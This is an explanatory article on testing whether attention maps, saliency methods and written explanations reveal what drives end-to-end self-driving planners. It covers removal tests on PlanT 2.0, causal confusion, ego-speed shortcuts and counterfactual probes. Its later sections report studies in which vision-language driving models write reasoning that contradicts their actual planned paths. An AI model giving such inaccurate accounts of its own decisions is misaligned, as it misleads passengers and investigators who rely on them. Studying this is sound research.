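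A more sensitive test would run each scene in many random orders, with and without the object, and compare the averages. Averaging would cancel most of the shuffling noise, making smaller effects detectable.

### Turning the attention weights into a list of relevant objects

PlanT 2.0 has eight layers with eight heads each, so every output token gives every object 64 separate weights. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez combined them in three ways:

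- **Last** averages the heads in the final layer and ignores the other layers.
- **Sum** adds the weights from all heads and layers, as Renz and colleagues did.
- **Rollout**, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), multiplies the layers together after averaging the heads in each. To correct for the content that a token keeps, it adds 1 to the weight that the token gives itself.

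In an example network with two layers and one head, the plan token gives a crossing car a weight of 0.1 in each layer. In the first layer, the token of the car ahead gives the crossing car a weight of 0.6. In the second layer, the plan token gives the car ahead a weight of 0.5. Last gives the crossing car 0.1 and Sum gives it 0.2. Rollout adds the indirect route, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, for a total of about 0.5. Rollout can therefore credit an object whose information reached the plan through another object's token.

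Each object's final score is the sum of its scores for two speed tokens and 20 path tokens, whereas R takes the larger of the speed and path effects. A crossing car that makes the planner brake without changing path could therefore have high weights in the two speed tokens and still rank low overall. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez don't report separate results for speed and steering, so it is unclear how much this matters.

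To decide which objects attention marks as relevant, they ranked the objects by score and looked for the first large drop, where the ratio of one score to the next one down exceeded a threshold β. They counted all objects above the drop as relevant.

With scores of 0.40, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.10, the ratios of each score to the next are about 1.14, 2.33 and 1.5. If β is 1.1, the rule stops at the first ratio and picks one object. If β is 1.5, it stops at the second ratio and picks two objects. If β is 2.5, no ratio is large enough and it picks none.

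### How often attention and removal agreed

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez compared the two lists by recall, the share of relevant objects that attention selected, and precision, the share of selected objects that were relevant. Last did worst on both. Sum had higher recall than Rollout because an object can get a high total from strong attention in only a few heads, but this also lets in irrelevant objects. Rollout was more selective and had higher precision.

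The table gives the results for Sum. Recall was highest at β = 1.1 and precision at β = 2.0. The table reports each at its best setting, so no single setting gives both sets of figures.

| Measure | Straight, single lane | Straight, several lanes | Intersection, single lane | Intersection, several lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% |
| Recall, two relevant objects | no such scenes | 48.6% | 48.1% | 47.6% |
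| Precision, one object picked | 27.9% | 25.1% | 52.0% | 50.9% |
| Precision, two objects picked | 25.8% | 18.5% | 49.4% | 47.3% |

On a straight single-lane road, only the vehicle ahead is likely to matter, and attention nearly always ranks it high. But attention also ranks that vehicle high when it is moving too fast to hold the car up, which is one reason precision is so low. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this pattern comes from PDM-Lite, which sets its speed by its distance from the object ahead and their relative speed.

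Misleading attention scores are more dangerous at intersections. In one published scene, attention highlights the vehicle directly ahead, which is already leaving the intersection, but not another vehicle crossing the car's path. Deleting the crossing vehicle changes the plan, while deleting the vehicle ahead makes no relevant difference. An investigator who relied on the attention scores would blame the wrong vehicle for the braking.

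When a scene has two relevant objects, a rule that names only one can find at most 50 percent of them. At β = 1.1 the rule stops at the first drop of more than 10 percent, which will often come right after the top object. The figures of about 48 percent are just under the 50 percent limit, so attention probably ranked one of the two relevant objects first in most of these scenes, and the cut-off then discarded the other. Checking whether the second relevant object ranked second would have shown how much of the failure is due to the cut-off.

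The rule may also lower precision, because it compares objects only with one another. Suppose the map and route tokens get most of the attention, a distant car gets 0.02 and a farther one gets 0.005. The first car has four times the score of the second, so the rule picks it at any β below 4, although it received hardly any attention. The strict definition of relevance lowers precision further, since picking an object that changes the planned speed by 1.9 metres per second counts as a false alarm.

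However, these objections don't explain the missed crossing vehicle, or why recall was only about 85 percent at intersections where the rule had just one relevant object to find. Some of those misses may have occurred because the two speed tokens contribute little to the score, but that would still be a reason for caution about maps that merge attention from the whole plan.

### Why the two studies disagree

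Yang and colleagues use a two-part score that measures whether image regions are sufficient for the planned path and whether they are necessary. Renz and colleagues tested whether one vehicle was sufficient for the expert to drive well. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested whether each object was necessary to PlanT 2.0's own plan.

A ranking can therefore do well on the 2022 test and badly on the 2026 one. If attention picks a harmless vehicle on an otherwise empty straight road, the expert sees that vehicle and drives normally, so the score doesn't fall. In the 2026 test, the same pick lowers precision.

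The 2022 test was also more forgiving because PlanT had time to correct a wrong ranking. It ranked the vehicles again at every step, so a crossing vehicle that it ranked too low at first could reach the top of the list in time for the expert to brake. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez, by contrast, counted every snapshot separately. According to Gerstenecker and colleagues, the original PlanT also drove at unnaturally low speeds, which would have left more time for such corrections.

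The planners' inputs also differ. The original PlanT listed only vehicles within 30 metres, while PlanT 2.0 has a longer and more varied list, so it has more chances to give weight to something irrelevant. No published comparison applies both tests to the same planner in the same scenes.

The 2022 result is useful evidence for an engineer who wants to know which vehicle a backup braking system should watch. The 2026 test is more relevant to an investigator asking why PlanT braked, because it measures PlanT 2.0's own response. But its evidence is limited to simulated snapshots with perfect object lists, and Gerstenecker and colleagues found that PlanT 2.0 had learned shortcuts from the simulator's repetitive scenarios. Attention and removal results might agree more often or less often on real roads.

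### Human labels as the standard

Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) judged attention against people's opinions in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*. They collected 409 short bird's-eye-view videos of CARLA drives and hired 188 licensed drivers to label them. The drivers marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch if they had to take over the car at the end of the video. At least five drivers saw each video, and an object counted as important if three or more marked it.

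Gupta and colleagues used average precision to compare several ways of predicting these labels. Average precision is 1 if every important object ranks above every unimportant one.

| Method | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Treat every object as equally important | 0.159 |
| Remove each vehicle and measure the change in the plan | 0.466 |
| PlanT's attention | 0.572 |
| Distance from the car | 0.630 |
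| Removal combined with imagined changes of motion | 0.710 |

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez cite this study as evidence for attention when relevance is defined by safety. The table gives little support for this, since PlanT's attention did worse than ranking objects by distance. Gupta and colleagues attribute the result to PlanT's short horizon of four future positions, which they say concentrates its attention on a few of the nearest objects.

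Distance did far worse than attention in the test by Renz and colleagues. The difference probably comes from what each test rewards. A cautious person watches several nearby vehicles in case one swerves, whereas the rule-based expert needs to see the one vehicle it is about to hit.

Removal alone scored even lower than attention, but this doesn't show that attention is more faithful, because Gupta and colleagues tested removal on a different driving network, LAV, by deleting vehicles' points from its laser scan. Removal also measures only a vehicle's present influence, while the labels include vehicles that might become dangerous. The best method covers those by checking whether a vehicle that braked hard, sped up or changed lane would collide with the car. For pedestrians it uses only distance.

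Human labels therefore measure how plausible a map is. In one scene, removing a black truck made LAV plan to slow down. Gupta and colleagues count this as an error in estimating the truck's importance, caused by LAV's faulty prediction. The result is useful to a developer checking faithfulness, because the truck affected the plan in a way no sensible driver would expect.

People also disagree about which road users affect the driver. In *CausalAgents* (2022), five people labelled each recorded traffic scene, and 24 percent of the road users on the final list had been chosen by only one of them.

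Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026), in *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, give a specific example of the gap between people and planners. A car approaches a T-shaped junction at 50 kilometres per hour while another vehicle stops to let it pass. The planned path is exactly the same with and without the waiting vehicle, yet the labels of Gupta and colleagues would mark a vehicle in that position as important. (The planner in this example is Autoware, a modular open-source driving system, and not an end-to-end network.)

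### Two cars that block the same turn

Lusvarghi and colleagues also give a traffic example of how redundant cues can mislead a removal test. A car waits to turn left at a junction while two other vehicles approach. Deleting either vehicle alone leaves the plan unchanged, so both appear irrelevant.

To solve this, they start from an empty road and add one vehicle at a time. Either vehicle alone makes the car wait, so both now count as relevant. In another example, adding a vehicle that crosses the car's path shifts the car's planned positions over the next five seconds by an average of 6.1 metres.

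However, adding vehicles to an empty road fails in the opposite case, when two vehicles matter only together. In a scene from the November study, two slow vehicles ahead block both lanes. Deleting either one opens a lane, so removal correctly shows that both are relevant. The vehicle in the neighbouring lane would have little effect if added alone to an empty road, because the car's own lane would be free.

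| Situation | Deleting one vehicle | Adding one vehicle to an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Either vehicle alone would make the car wait | Misses both | Finds both |
| Only both vehicles together slow the car down | Finds both | Misses the one in the next lane |

This matters for the November results because Lusvarghi and Gozalvez used removal there. If two vehicles blocked a left turn and attention picked one of them, their test counted it as a false alarm. Such situations are most likely at intersections, so the precision of about 50 percent measured there may be too low. They don't report how many such scenes there were.

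Removing several supposedly irrelevant road users at once can reveal effects that single removals miss, as *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer* (2023) points out in its work on predicting road users' movements. This is practical with an object list. The original PlanT needs about 11 milliseconds per run, so testing all 45 pairs among ten objects would take about half a second, and testing all 1,024 possible combinations about 11 seconds. These times are too long for use in a moving car but short enough for an investigator.

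### Removing objects from real camera images

Most end-to-end driving networks take camera images, so removing an object also requires filling in the background behind it. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *What Do They See?*, tested this kind of removal on Alpamayo 1, a vision-language-action driving model from NVIDIA. They chose 210 street scenes from nuScenes, removed one detected object at a time from the front camera's image, and used a Google image generator to fill the gap with realistic background. Alpamayo 1 randomly samples several possible paths for each image, so they compared the average path before and after the removal.

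Some results make sense. Removing a clearly red traffic light moved the path by 0.76 metres on average, compared with 0.23 metres for a green one, although the colour could be determined for only 119 of the 531 lights. Other results don't make sense, such as a tennis racket being the most influential object in one scene, and a pedestrian who had already crossed ranking above one stepping into the car's way in another.

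The rankings were also unstable. When Panda and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, only 39.7 percent of the objects in the top three stayed there, and 5.7 percent of all objects kept their exact rank. They conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object and instead combines several cues, such as two red lights and a person on the crossing. Removing only one of these would change little, as with the two cars at the junction.

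Random variation is a simpler explanation for at least part of the instability. Two runs on the same unchanged image would also produce different average paths, and Panda and colleagues don't report by how much. Removing a car moved the path by less than 0.4 metres in three-quarters of cases, so random variation of a few tenths of a metre could reorder most of the list. Removing an object brought the model's best path closer to the human driver's path in 49.3 percent of cases, about what chance would produce.

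The averages over whole classes of objects are more trustworthy, because random variation should affect red and green lights about equally. However, Panda and colleagues blacked out all cameras except the front one and gave the model a single still image, so the results may not carry over to normal driving. Measuring the noise level, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did by shuffling their lists, would show which single-object effects are real.

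## Cues the maps miss: the car's own motion, pose and other inputs

Many end-to-end driving networks take in speed, acceleration, past positions, a route command such as "turn left" or a written prompt alongside the camera images. Any of these can change the steering or braking, but none appears in the images, so a tester can't delete it from the scene as they could a pedestrian.

VisualBackProp and Grad-CAM use a convolutional network's feature maps, so they give no value to a speed reading that enters the network after those maps are computed. Attention maps can also miss the speed. In some planners, the speed is part of the query, the list of numbers that the network compares with each part of the scene. It then influences where the attention goes and also reaches the output directly, but has no attention weight of its own. Integrated Gradients can give the speed an attribution as it does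 a pixel, but a developer who displays only the pixel attributions won't see it.

A network can also infer the car's speed from successive camera frames and its angle to the road from the slant of the lane lines. These cues are spread over lane lines, kerbs and other cars, which a map would probably mark anyway.

### The brake light on the dashboard

The best-known example of such a fault is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). Two identical networks are trained to drive from the same recordings. Network A's input images show the windscreen and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both imitate the recordings well, but only B drives well on the road, because A has learned to brake when the light is on, even though the light is an effect of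 braking.

Training doesn't correct this because following the light works well on the recordings. Suppose the driver brakes for 20 consecutive frames in every 200, and the light shows what the driver did one frame earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is then wrong only at the first frame of braking and the first frame after braking ends, so it is 99 percent accurate. But a car that drives itself by this rule starts with the light off, so it never brakes.

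De Haan and his co-authors call this causal misidentification, though it's now usually called causal confusion. This kind of shortcut arises easily in driving because the driver's last action influences both the current scene and the next action, so traces of the last action in the scene predict the next one without causing it.

A map could reveal this fault because the light occupies pixels, and a faithful map would mark it on a frame where the car is already braking. But the dangerous frame has a pedestrian ahead and the light still off. When off, the light produces little activation for VisualBackProp to display and is nearly as dark as the black baseline of Integrated Gradients, so both maps might leave it unmarked. A developer who examined only the frames where the network failed to brake could miss the cause.

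De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect by adding the previous action to the input of several standard control tasks. In three Atari games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. They trained identical networks with and without this input, and the networks that had it needed many more demonstrations to perform well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings better than the other network but scored lower when it played.

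They also cite another group's driving experiment in the video game GTA V. A network that received the car's past positions had a lower prediction error on recordings than one that didn't (0.834 against 0.989 on the group's measure). When driving, it covered only 54 percent as much distance as the other network and averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38. The collision counts varied a lot between runs, but it also did worse on distance and on the number of human interventions. A map could show this reliance on past positions if they were drawn into the image as a trail, but not if they entered the network as a list of coordinates.

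Their remedy relies on interventions. Suppose the input consists of n separate factors, such as the pedestrian, the lane and the brake light. They train one network that works with any subset of them:

$$\pi_G(X)=f\big([X\odot G,\;G]\big)$$

X contains the factors, and G is a list of n zeros and ones that turn each factor off or on. The network f also receives G, so it can distinguish a missing factor from one whose value is zero. After training, the team tests how well the network acts with different subsets of factors. A linear regression then estimates how much each factor helps or harms performance, and the search concentrates on the promising subsets. Alternatively, the team asks the expert what to do in situations where the network's actions differ most between subsets.

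In the dashboard light example, input subsets that include the light would lead to crashes, and the regression would give it a negative weight. A heat map can at most show that the network uses the light. To recognise this as a mistake, someone has to know that the expert doesn't use the light, or let the network drive and see what happens.

### Cars that stop and do not restart

In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found causal confusion in a network that drove in the CARLA simulator. The network receives one camera image, the car's speed and a route command. It needs the speed because a single image doesn't show whether the car should speed up or slow down.

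In the training data, a car that is stopped, for example at a red light, nearly always stays still in the next frame. The network therefore learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. It stopped too often and had trouble starting again, which Codevilla and his co-authors call the inertia problem. They counted a test drive as failed because of inertia if the car stood still, without any attempt to accelerate, for at least the last 8 seconds before the time limit.

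The share of such failures rose with the amount of training data. Most of the additional recordings showed the same few behaviours. Of the networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, the one trained on 10 hours did best in most conditions.

A heat map over the camera image couldn't have shown this fault. If the light turns green and the car doesn't move, the map might mark the light, and a viewer would conclude that the network had detected it and was being cautious. A developer could find the cause by keeping the image fixed, changing the speed reading from zero to a few metres per second, and checking whether the network accelerates the car.

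Codevilla and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by also training the image-processing layers to predict the car's speed. The network then depends less on the speed reading because it can use visual signs of speed, such as free space ahead, curves and the state of traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, the success rate rose from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart.

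The remedy also makes a heat map harder to interpret. A traffic light highlighted on the map may now mean that the network obeys the light, or that it uses the light to estimate the car's speed. In the second case, the shortcut now relies on the image, and the map can highlight it but make it look like good driving.

The problem can also be stronger in one copy of a network than in another. Of two networks that differed only in the random seed used for training, one hit other vehicles more often, while the other tended to stop even when there was no danger. Findings from one trained copy, including its heat maps, may therefore not hold for another.

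### Planning well without looking

The inertia problem appears only when the network drives. In open-loop tests, which compare the network's plan with a recording, relying on the car's own motion can raise the score. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* with Ego-MLP, a small network without camera input. It plans the next three seconds from only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and route command.

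They compared it with two camera-based planners, UniAD and VAD-Base, on the nuScenes dataset. They ran both planners with and without the ego state, and also tested a rule that continues straight at the current speed. The path error is the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path. A curb collision means the planned path crosses the edge of the road.

| Planner | Path error | Collisions | Curb collisions |
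|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, cameras only | 1.03 m | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| UniAD, cameras and ego state | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD-Base, cameras only | 1.25 m | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| VAD-Base, cameras and ego state | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| Straight on at current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |

Ego-MLP matches the best camera-based versions on the two usual measures, path error and collisions. One reason is that 73.9 percent of nuScenes is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough. But on curb collisions, a measure that Li et al. introduced, Ego-MLP runs off the road almost twice as often as UniAD with ego state, so the cameras do contribute something.

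A network without camera input can score well even if planners with cameras do use their images, so Li and colleagues tested VAD, a planner with cameras, directly. When they replaced all the camera images with blank ones, VAD's detection of objects and lanes failed completely, but its planned paths got only slightly worse. Changing the speed reading instead altered the paths a lot, and at a reading of 100 metres per second the plans became absurd.

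It is worrying that VAD responded strongly to a false speed but weakly to the loss of every camera. The response to speed isn't a fault by itself, since any planner that uses speed sensibly will plan a longer path when the reading is higher, and 100 metres per second is far outside normal driving.

An ordinary heat map doesn't show how much the plan depends on the image compared with the ego state. VisualBackProp rescales its values to run from 0 to 1, and attention weights always add up to 1, so either map would be just as bright whether the image determined the whole plan or only a hundredth of it. A developer could compare the two inputs by computing Integrated Gradients without rescaling and setting the total attribution of the pixels against that of the ego state, although the result would depend on the baseline chosen for each.

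A random sample of nuScenes scenes will contain mostly straight driving, where the ego state may be enough to produce the plan and a heat map has little to explain. The 26.1 percent that is not straight driving would be a better test of heat maps.

### Moving things around in PlanT 2.0

PlanT 2.0 plans from a list of objects, so a tester can change inputs that are hard to edit in a photograph. Gerstenecker and colleagues looked for shortcuts in their own planner by moving, turning or removing one thing at a time in CARLA scenes.

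The first test used roadworks, where the car has to steer around a barrier of cones behind a warning sign. With the cones removed and the sign left in place, the planner drove on as though the road were clear. It had learned to react to the cones and ignore the sign. With the roadworks moved into the opposite lane or beside the road, the planner still swerved as if they were in its own lane. CARLA's roadworks vary so little that a fixed reaction to cones worked throughout training.

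An attention map could have revealed part of this. Each object has its own weights, so a high weight on the cones and a low one on the sign would have been a useful hint. But the cones could have equally high weights in all three positions, and the map would then show that the planner attended to them but not that it got their lane wrong.

The next test found a fault involving the car's own angle. PlanT 2.0 imitates a rule-based expert that starts to pull out around an obstacle only when the oncoming lane is free, and then always completes the manoeuvre. In the recordings, a car that has already turned outwards therefore always has a clear road. Gerstenecker and his co-authors took four scenes in which oncoming traffic made overtaking unsafe and rotated the car on the spot. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed, which would have taken the car into the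 oncoming traffic.

PlanT 2.0 was trained on slightly rotated and shifted positions to help it recover from small errors. This reduced the effect but did not remove it.

Neither attention nor deleting single objects would find the cause, because the car's angle isn't an object in the list. The planner can infer the angle only from how the route, the road map and all the other boxes are turned relative to the car. If a tester deleted the oncoming vehicle after the car had turned, the plan might not change. The tester would correctly conclude that the planner was ignoring that vehicle, but would have to vary the angle to find out why.

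In another scene, a parked vehicle pulls out in front of the car. As the team moved the car closer, the planner at first slowed down, but at less than 6 metres it planned to drive on into the vehicle at 36 kilometres per hour. CARLA triggers the parked vehicle according to the car's speed, and the expert always brakes at about the same point, so a very late cut-in never occurs in the training data. The planner had also learned to recognise the arrangement of parked cars and to brake before anything moved. The team changed only one recorded scene, so the 6-metre limit may be different in other scenes.

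The planner doesn't receive the car's speed, so in that scene it planned to drive at 36 kilometres per hour even if the car was already standing still. The team left speed out because including it had made the planner worse overall in preliminary experiments. The team attributes this to causal confusion, as Codevilla and colleagues had found.

Leaving out the car's speed created a different problem. In a scene with a pedestrian crossing the road, the team raised the speed limit from 50 to 100 and then 120 kilometres per hour, and the planned stopping point moved closer to the pedestrian each time. The planner apparently treated a high limit as a sign that the car was going fast and needed more distance to brake. A slow car on a fast road might therefore stop braking too early, or even accelerate. The speed limit has its own token, so attention to it could be measured, but a map of the road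 users and roadworks would leave it out.

All these tests took place in a simulator, with a perfect list of objects and an expert that behaves very regularly. Gerstenecker et al. expect camera-based networks trained on the same data to have similar faults in CARLA, but are more cautious about extending this to driving outside the simulator.

### Speed and history as text

Vision-language-action driving models often receive the car's speed, past positions and route as text. This text becomes tokens with attention weights, so researchers can measure how much attention goes to the images and how much to the car's own motion.

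Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, made this count and checked it against interventions. They built a set of about 50,000 driving scenes from nuPlan, a dataset of real driving, with written reasoning for each scene. They used it to train versions of a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-VL, with different inputs. Most versions wrote an explanation before the planned path. The table gives scores out of 100 for three seconds of driving. In the closed-loop test, the other road users followed their recorded paths without reacting to the car.

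| Version of the model | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|---|
| Images, text about the car and route, written reasoning | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Text about the car and route only | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Images and written reasoning only | 54.56 | 79.19 |

The model without images did as well as the others, but scores fell sharply without the text about the car and route. The model without images had a collision rate of 2.45 percent, close to the first version's 2.15 percent, so few of the test scenes can have required much reaction to surroundings within three seconds.

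Each of these models had learned to do without the missing input, so the team also changed the inputs of the first version after training. They replaced the images with those of a contradictory scene, and the closed-loop score fell only from 92.38 to 92.27. When they replaced the decision in its written reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, the score fell to 92.17. On average, neither the images nor the reasoning had much effect. The scores don't show how far individual paths moved, so the images may have mattered in some scenes.

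The attention figures seem to point to the same conclusion. In the last layer, the images received 11.5 percent of the attention while the model wrote its reasoning and 1.8 percent while it wrote the path. As it wrote the path, the text about the car and route received 27.0 percent and the written reasoning 19.4 percent. Song and colleagues take this as support for their view that the planning relies on the text and hardly on the images.

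A low attention share alone does not prove that a network makes little use of an input. Here, information from the images could reach the path through the reasoning that the model wrote while attending to them. Without the swapped images, the 1.8 percent would not show whether the model used the images of the road.

The share can mislead in the other direction too. The written reasoning received almost a fifth of the attention, yet replacing its decision barely changed the score. About half of the attention went to text that was neither the reasoning nor the information about the car, presumably including the instructions, and few people would conclude that the instructions steer the car. (The attention figures also come from a version with further training by reinforcement learning, while the swaps used the version without it.)

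### Falsifying the car's motion

Song and his co-authors then tested the text directly with what they call a causal probe. They add a small sideways velocity to the reported motion of the car, leave the images unchanged, and measure how far the end of the planned path moves. They divide this by the distance the car would drift if the false velocity were true:

$$\mathrm{RID}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lVert p_i-\tilde p_i\rVert_2}{\delta\, v_i\, T}$$

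Here p and p̃ are the end points of the path before and after the change, v is the car's speed, T is the length of the plan in seconds, and δ is the size of the false velocity as a fraction of the speed. At 10 metres per second, with δ = 0.1 and a three-second plan, the drift is 3 metres. A value of 0 means the false velocity did not move the path's end point, and 1 means it moved the end point by the full drift.

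| False sideways velocity (share of speed) | Average shift of the end point | RID |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.55 m | 1.00 |
| 6% | 2.17 m | 1.47 |
| 8% | 3.75 m | 2.04 |
| 10% | 5.89 m | 2.17 |
| 30% | 15.46 m | 2.04 |

At 2 percent, the model treated the false velocity as correct. That may be reasonable, since a car's sensors usually measure its velocity more accurately than anyone could estimate it from pictures. From 6 percent upwards, the path moved farther than the false velocity would have carried the car, and at 10 percent it moved more than twice as far. A sideways velocity of 10 percent corresponds to moving about 6 degrees off the car's heading. The images clearly showed that the car was not moving this way, but the model did not use them to correct the error.

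In a second probe, the team mirrored the sideways part of the car's past positions, so that a history of moving left became one of moving right. The planned manoeuvre switched sides, but in every sample the team inspected, the written reasoning still supported the original manoeuvre, such as a left turn when the path went right. The explanation would have seemed sensible to a passenger but misled them about where the car was going.

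The car's motion also influenced OmniDrive more than the images did, even though this driving model was trained with counterfactual examples to reduce that reliance. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had no driving training, reacted less strongly but still had an RID of 1.35 at a false velocity of 10 percent.

### Masking one kind of input at a time

Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) ran a related experiment in *CausalDriveBench* on two driving models, OpenREAD and Alpamayo 1.5, and two general-purpose ones. They chose a scene in which the car accelerates straight through a green light, and masked the image tokens, the tokens for the car's past motion, or both. Then they replaced the model's own reasoning with five false versions in turn. One warned of a pedestrian, one claimed the light had turned red and called for emergency braking, one called for fast acceleration, and two called for a left or a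 right turn. If the reasoning controls the path, these should produce five clearly different paths.

In a second series, they masked the reasoning as well and compared the path with the one the human driver took.

| Inputs left in place | Effect of false reasoning, OpenREAD | Effect of false reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5 | Path error without reasoning, OpenREAD | Path error without reasoning, Alpamayo 1.5 |
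|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images and past motion | none | none | some | none |
| Images only | none | none | some | some |
| Past motion only | some | none | large | large |
| Neither | clear | none | large | large |

False reasoning never changed Alpamayo 1.5's path, and it changed OpenREAD's only when the images were removed. Chembu et al. conclude that, for these models and this scene, the written reasoning plays no real part in producing the path.

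The model was arguably right to ignore the false reasoning, since a model that sees a green light should not brake because a sentence claims the light is red. The result does not show that the model would drive better if it obeyed the text. It does show that the text is a poor guide to what determines the path, which matters to a passenger or investigator who relies on it.

The images seem to matter much more here than in Song et al.'s experiments. Masking them produced large errors even though the car was only driving straight, which its past motion should have been enough to predict. These models may use the cameras more, or the mask itself may have caused the errors because the models had never received input without images. The general-purpose models provide some evidence for the second explanation, since they produced nonsensical paths when only the reasoning was missing. The blind model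 in the earlier study had learned to work without images, so it did not have this problem.

One scene isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Chembu and colleagues call the experiment an existence proof. Their larger benchmark gives more evidence that text has little influence on the path. In 1,000 of its cases, a question changes the scene in words, for instance by supposing that the light had been red, and the planned path should change accordingly. Orion planned practically the same path in 98.7 percent of these cases, RecogDrive in 89.0 percent and SimLingo in 80.4 percent. WiseAD did best, adapting its path in the right direction in 48.7 percent.

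Across all 13 models in the benchmark, accuracy on questions about causes had almost no correlation with the error of the planned path (−0.1). A model's good explanation of the traffic is therefore weak evidence that its planned path takes the traffic into account.

### Looking for the car's motion inside the network

*Driving the Wrong Way* looks for internal features with a recognisable meaning, rather than important parts of the input, and then switches some of those features off. It studies two planners, GTRS and iPad, which score many candidate paths and choose the best.

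Its tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained on the planner's activations just before the scoring. A single activation usually mixes several meanings. The autoencoder rewrites the list of activations x as a combination of many learned patterns, of which only a few may be active at once:

$$x\approx Dz$$

Each column of D is a pattern, called a feature, and each number in z gives the strength of one feature. The researchers' preferred version has 256 features and keeps only the 64 strongest active for each candidate path. They interpret a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active. Some features respond to a car ahead, others to intersections or to yellow markings at left turns.

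They expected the car's speed, acceleration and route command to appear among the features, because both planners receive them as input. To check, they found the feature that correlated most strongly with each quantity and averaged these correlations. For GTRS with 256 features, the average was 0.85, where 1 would mean that every quantity had a perfectly correlated feature. Versions with 1,024 features scored lower, probably because they spread information about the car's motion over several features.

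This can detect an input that a heat map cannot show. But the correlation shows only that information about speed is present shortly before the decision, and GTRS might hardly use that information.

The study also explains why heat maps for single features can mislead. Each map shows which pixels contributed to a chosen feature. A feature that represents the lighting, the weather or the car's own speed has no natural location, but its map still has bright areas. In GTRS, the image-processing layers also tend to produce a bright spot in the centre of the image that is unrelated to the feature's meaning.

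For iPad, the researchers removed one input at a time and checked which features changed. Removing the rear camera changed none of them, and the output had no measurable gradient with respect to that camera. A saliency map normalised separately for each camera could still show bright areas in the rear view, even though the planner ignores that camera.

Their strongest evidence comes from setting three features in GTRS to zero. They chose one because it lowered several of the scores that GTRS gives to candidate paths, and the other two because they behaved similarly. With all three off, the overall driving score on the NAVSIM benchmark rose from 0.496 to 0.593, and the share of plans that stayed on the drivable area rose from about 75 to 88 percent. The score for progress along the route fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the planner became more cautious.

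Part of the gain makes up for the drop in score caused by the autoencoder. GTRS scored 0.524 without the autoencoder, so the net improvement is about 0.07. The paper reports no comparison with three randomly chosen features, which would show whether the gain depends on these particular ones.

The researchers also chose the three features for their influence on the scores, not for any link to the car's speed or acceleration. The experiment shows that switching off a feature can change how GTRS drives, but it doesn't test how strongly GTRS relies on the car's own motion. The researchers could test this by switching off the features that correlate best with speed and checking whether a false speed reading still changes the chosen path.

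## Experiments that change where the network attends

Researchers can change a network's attention during or after training. During training, they can add a penalty that pulls the attention towards cars, pedestrians or lane edges. If the network then drives better, this shows only that the guidance helped, because training adjusts the whole network. After training, they can raise the attention weights on one vehicle and measure how far the planned path moves, which shows how much the attention controls the path.

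### Teaching CIL++ to look at road users

In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) worked with CIL++, a network that takes images from three forward-facing cameras, the car's speed and a route command, and outputs steering and acceleration. A convolutional network turns the images into tokens, four attention layers exchange information between the tokens, and the network averages them before choosing an action. CIL++ drives well, but the team found its activation maps "far from human-readable" even when the driving was perfect. A developer can't learn much from such a map, though it could still be faithful if the network really draws on scattered patches.

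The team therefore gave the attention a target. The CARLA simulator can output the class and distance of every pixel, and they used this to make masks of vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. The masks cover objects up to 20 metres away in towns with single-lane roads and up to 40 metres in the others. Scaled down, a mask has one number M for each image token, and these numbers add up to 1. The attention A that each token receives in the last layer, averaged over the heads and over all the tokens giving attention, also adds up to 1. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one such set of shares is from another:

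$$L_{\mathrm{att}}=\sum_j M_j\log\frac{M_j}{A_j}$$

(The published version includes a small constant that prevents division by zero.)

Suppose three tokens represent a car, a lane line and a building. The mask is [0.5, 0.5, 0] and the attention is [0.25, 0.25, 0.5]. The loss is 0.5 × log 2 + 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.69, and it falls to zero if the attention matches the mask. The building adds no term to the loss, so attention on it raises the loss only by taking weight away from the car and the lane line.

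Training minimises this attention loss together with the usual imitation error. Porres and colleagues tried weights between 0.1 and 10 for it and kept 10, with the imitation error weighted at 1. CIL++ needs the masks only during training.

The table gives closed-loop results from CARLA in weather absent from the training data. The success rate is the share of routes on which the car reached its destination, and the driving score also penalises infractions.

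| Training | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours, ordinary training | 41.3% | 60.5 |
| 14 hours, attention loss | 79.3% | 85.7 |
| 14 hours, attention loss with noisy masks | 71.3% | 80.4 |
| 55 hours, ordinary training | 70.0% | 36.5 |
| 55 hours, attention loss | 73.3% | 58.2 |

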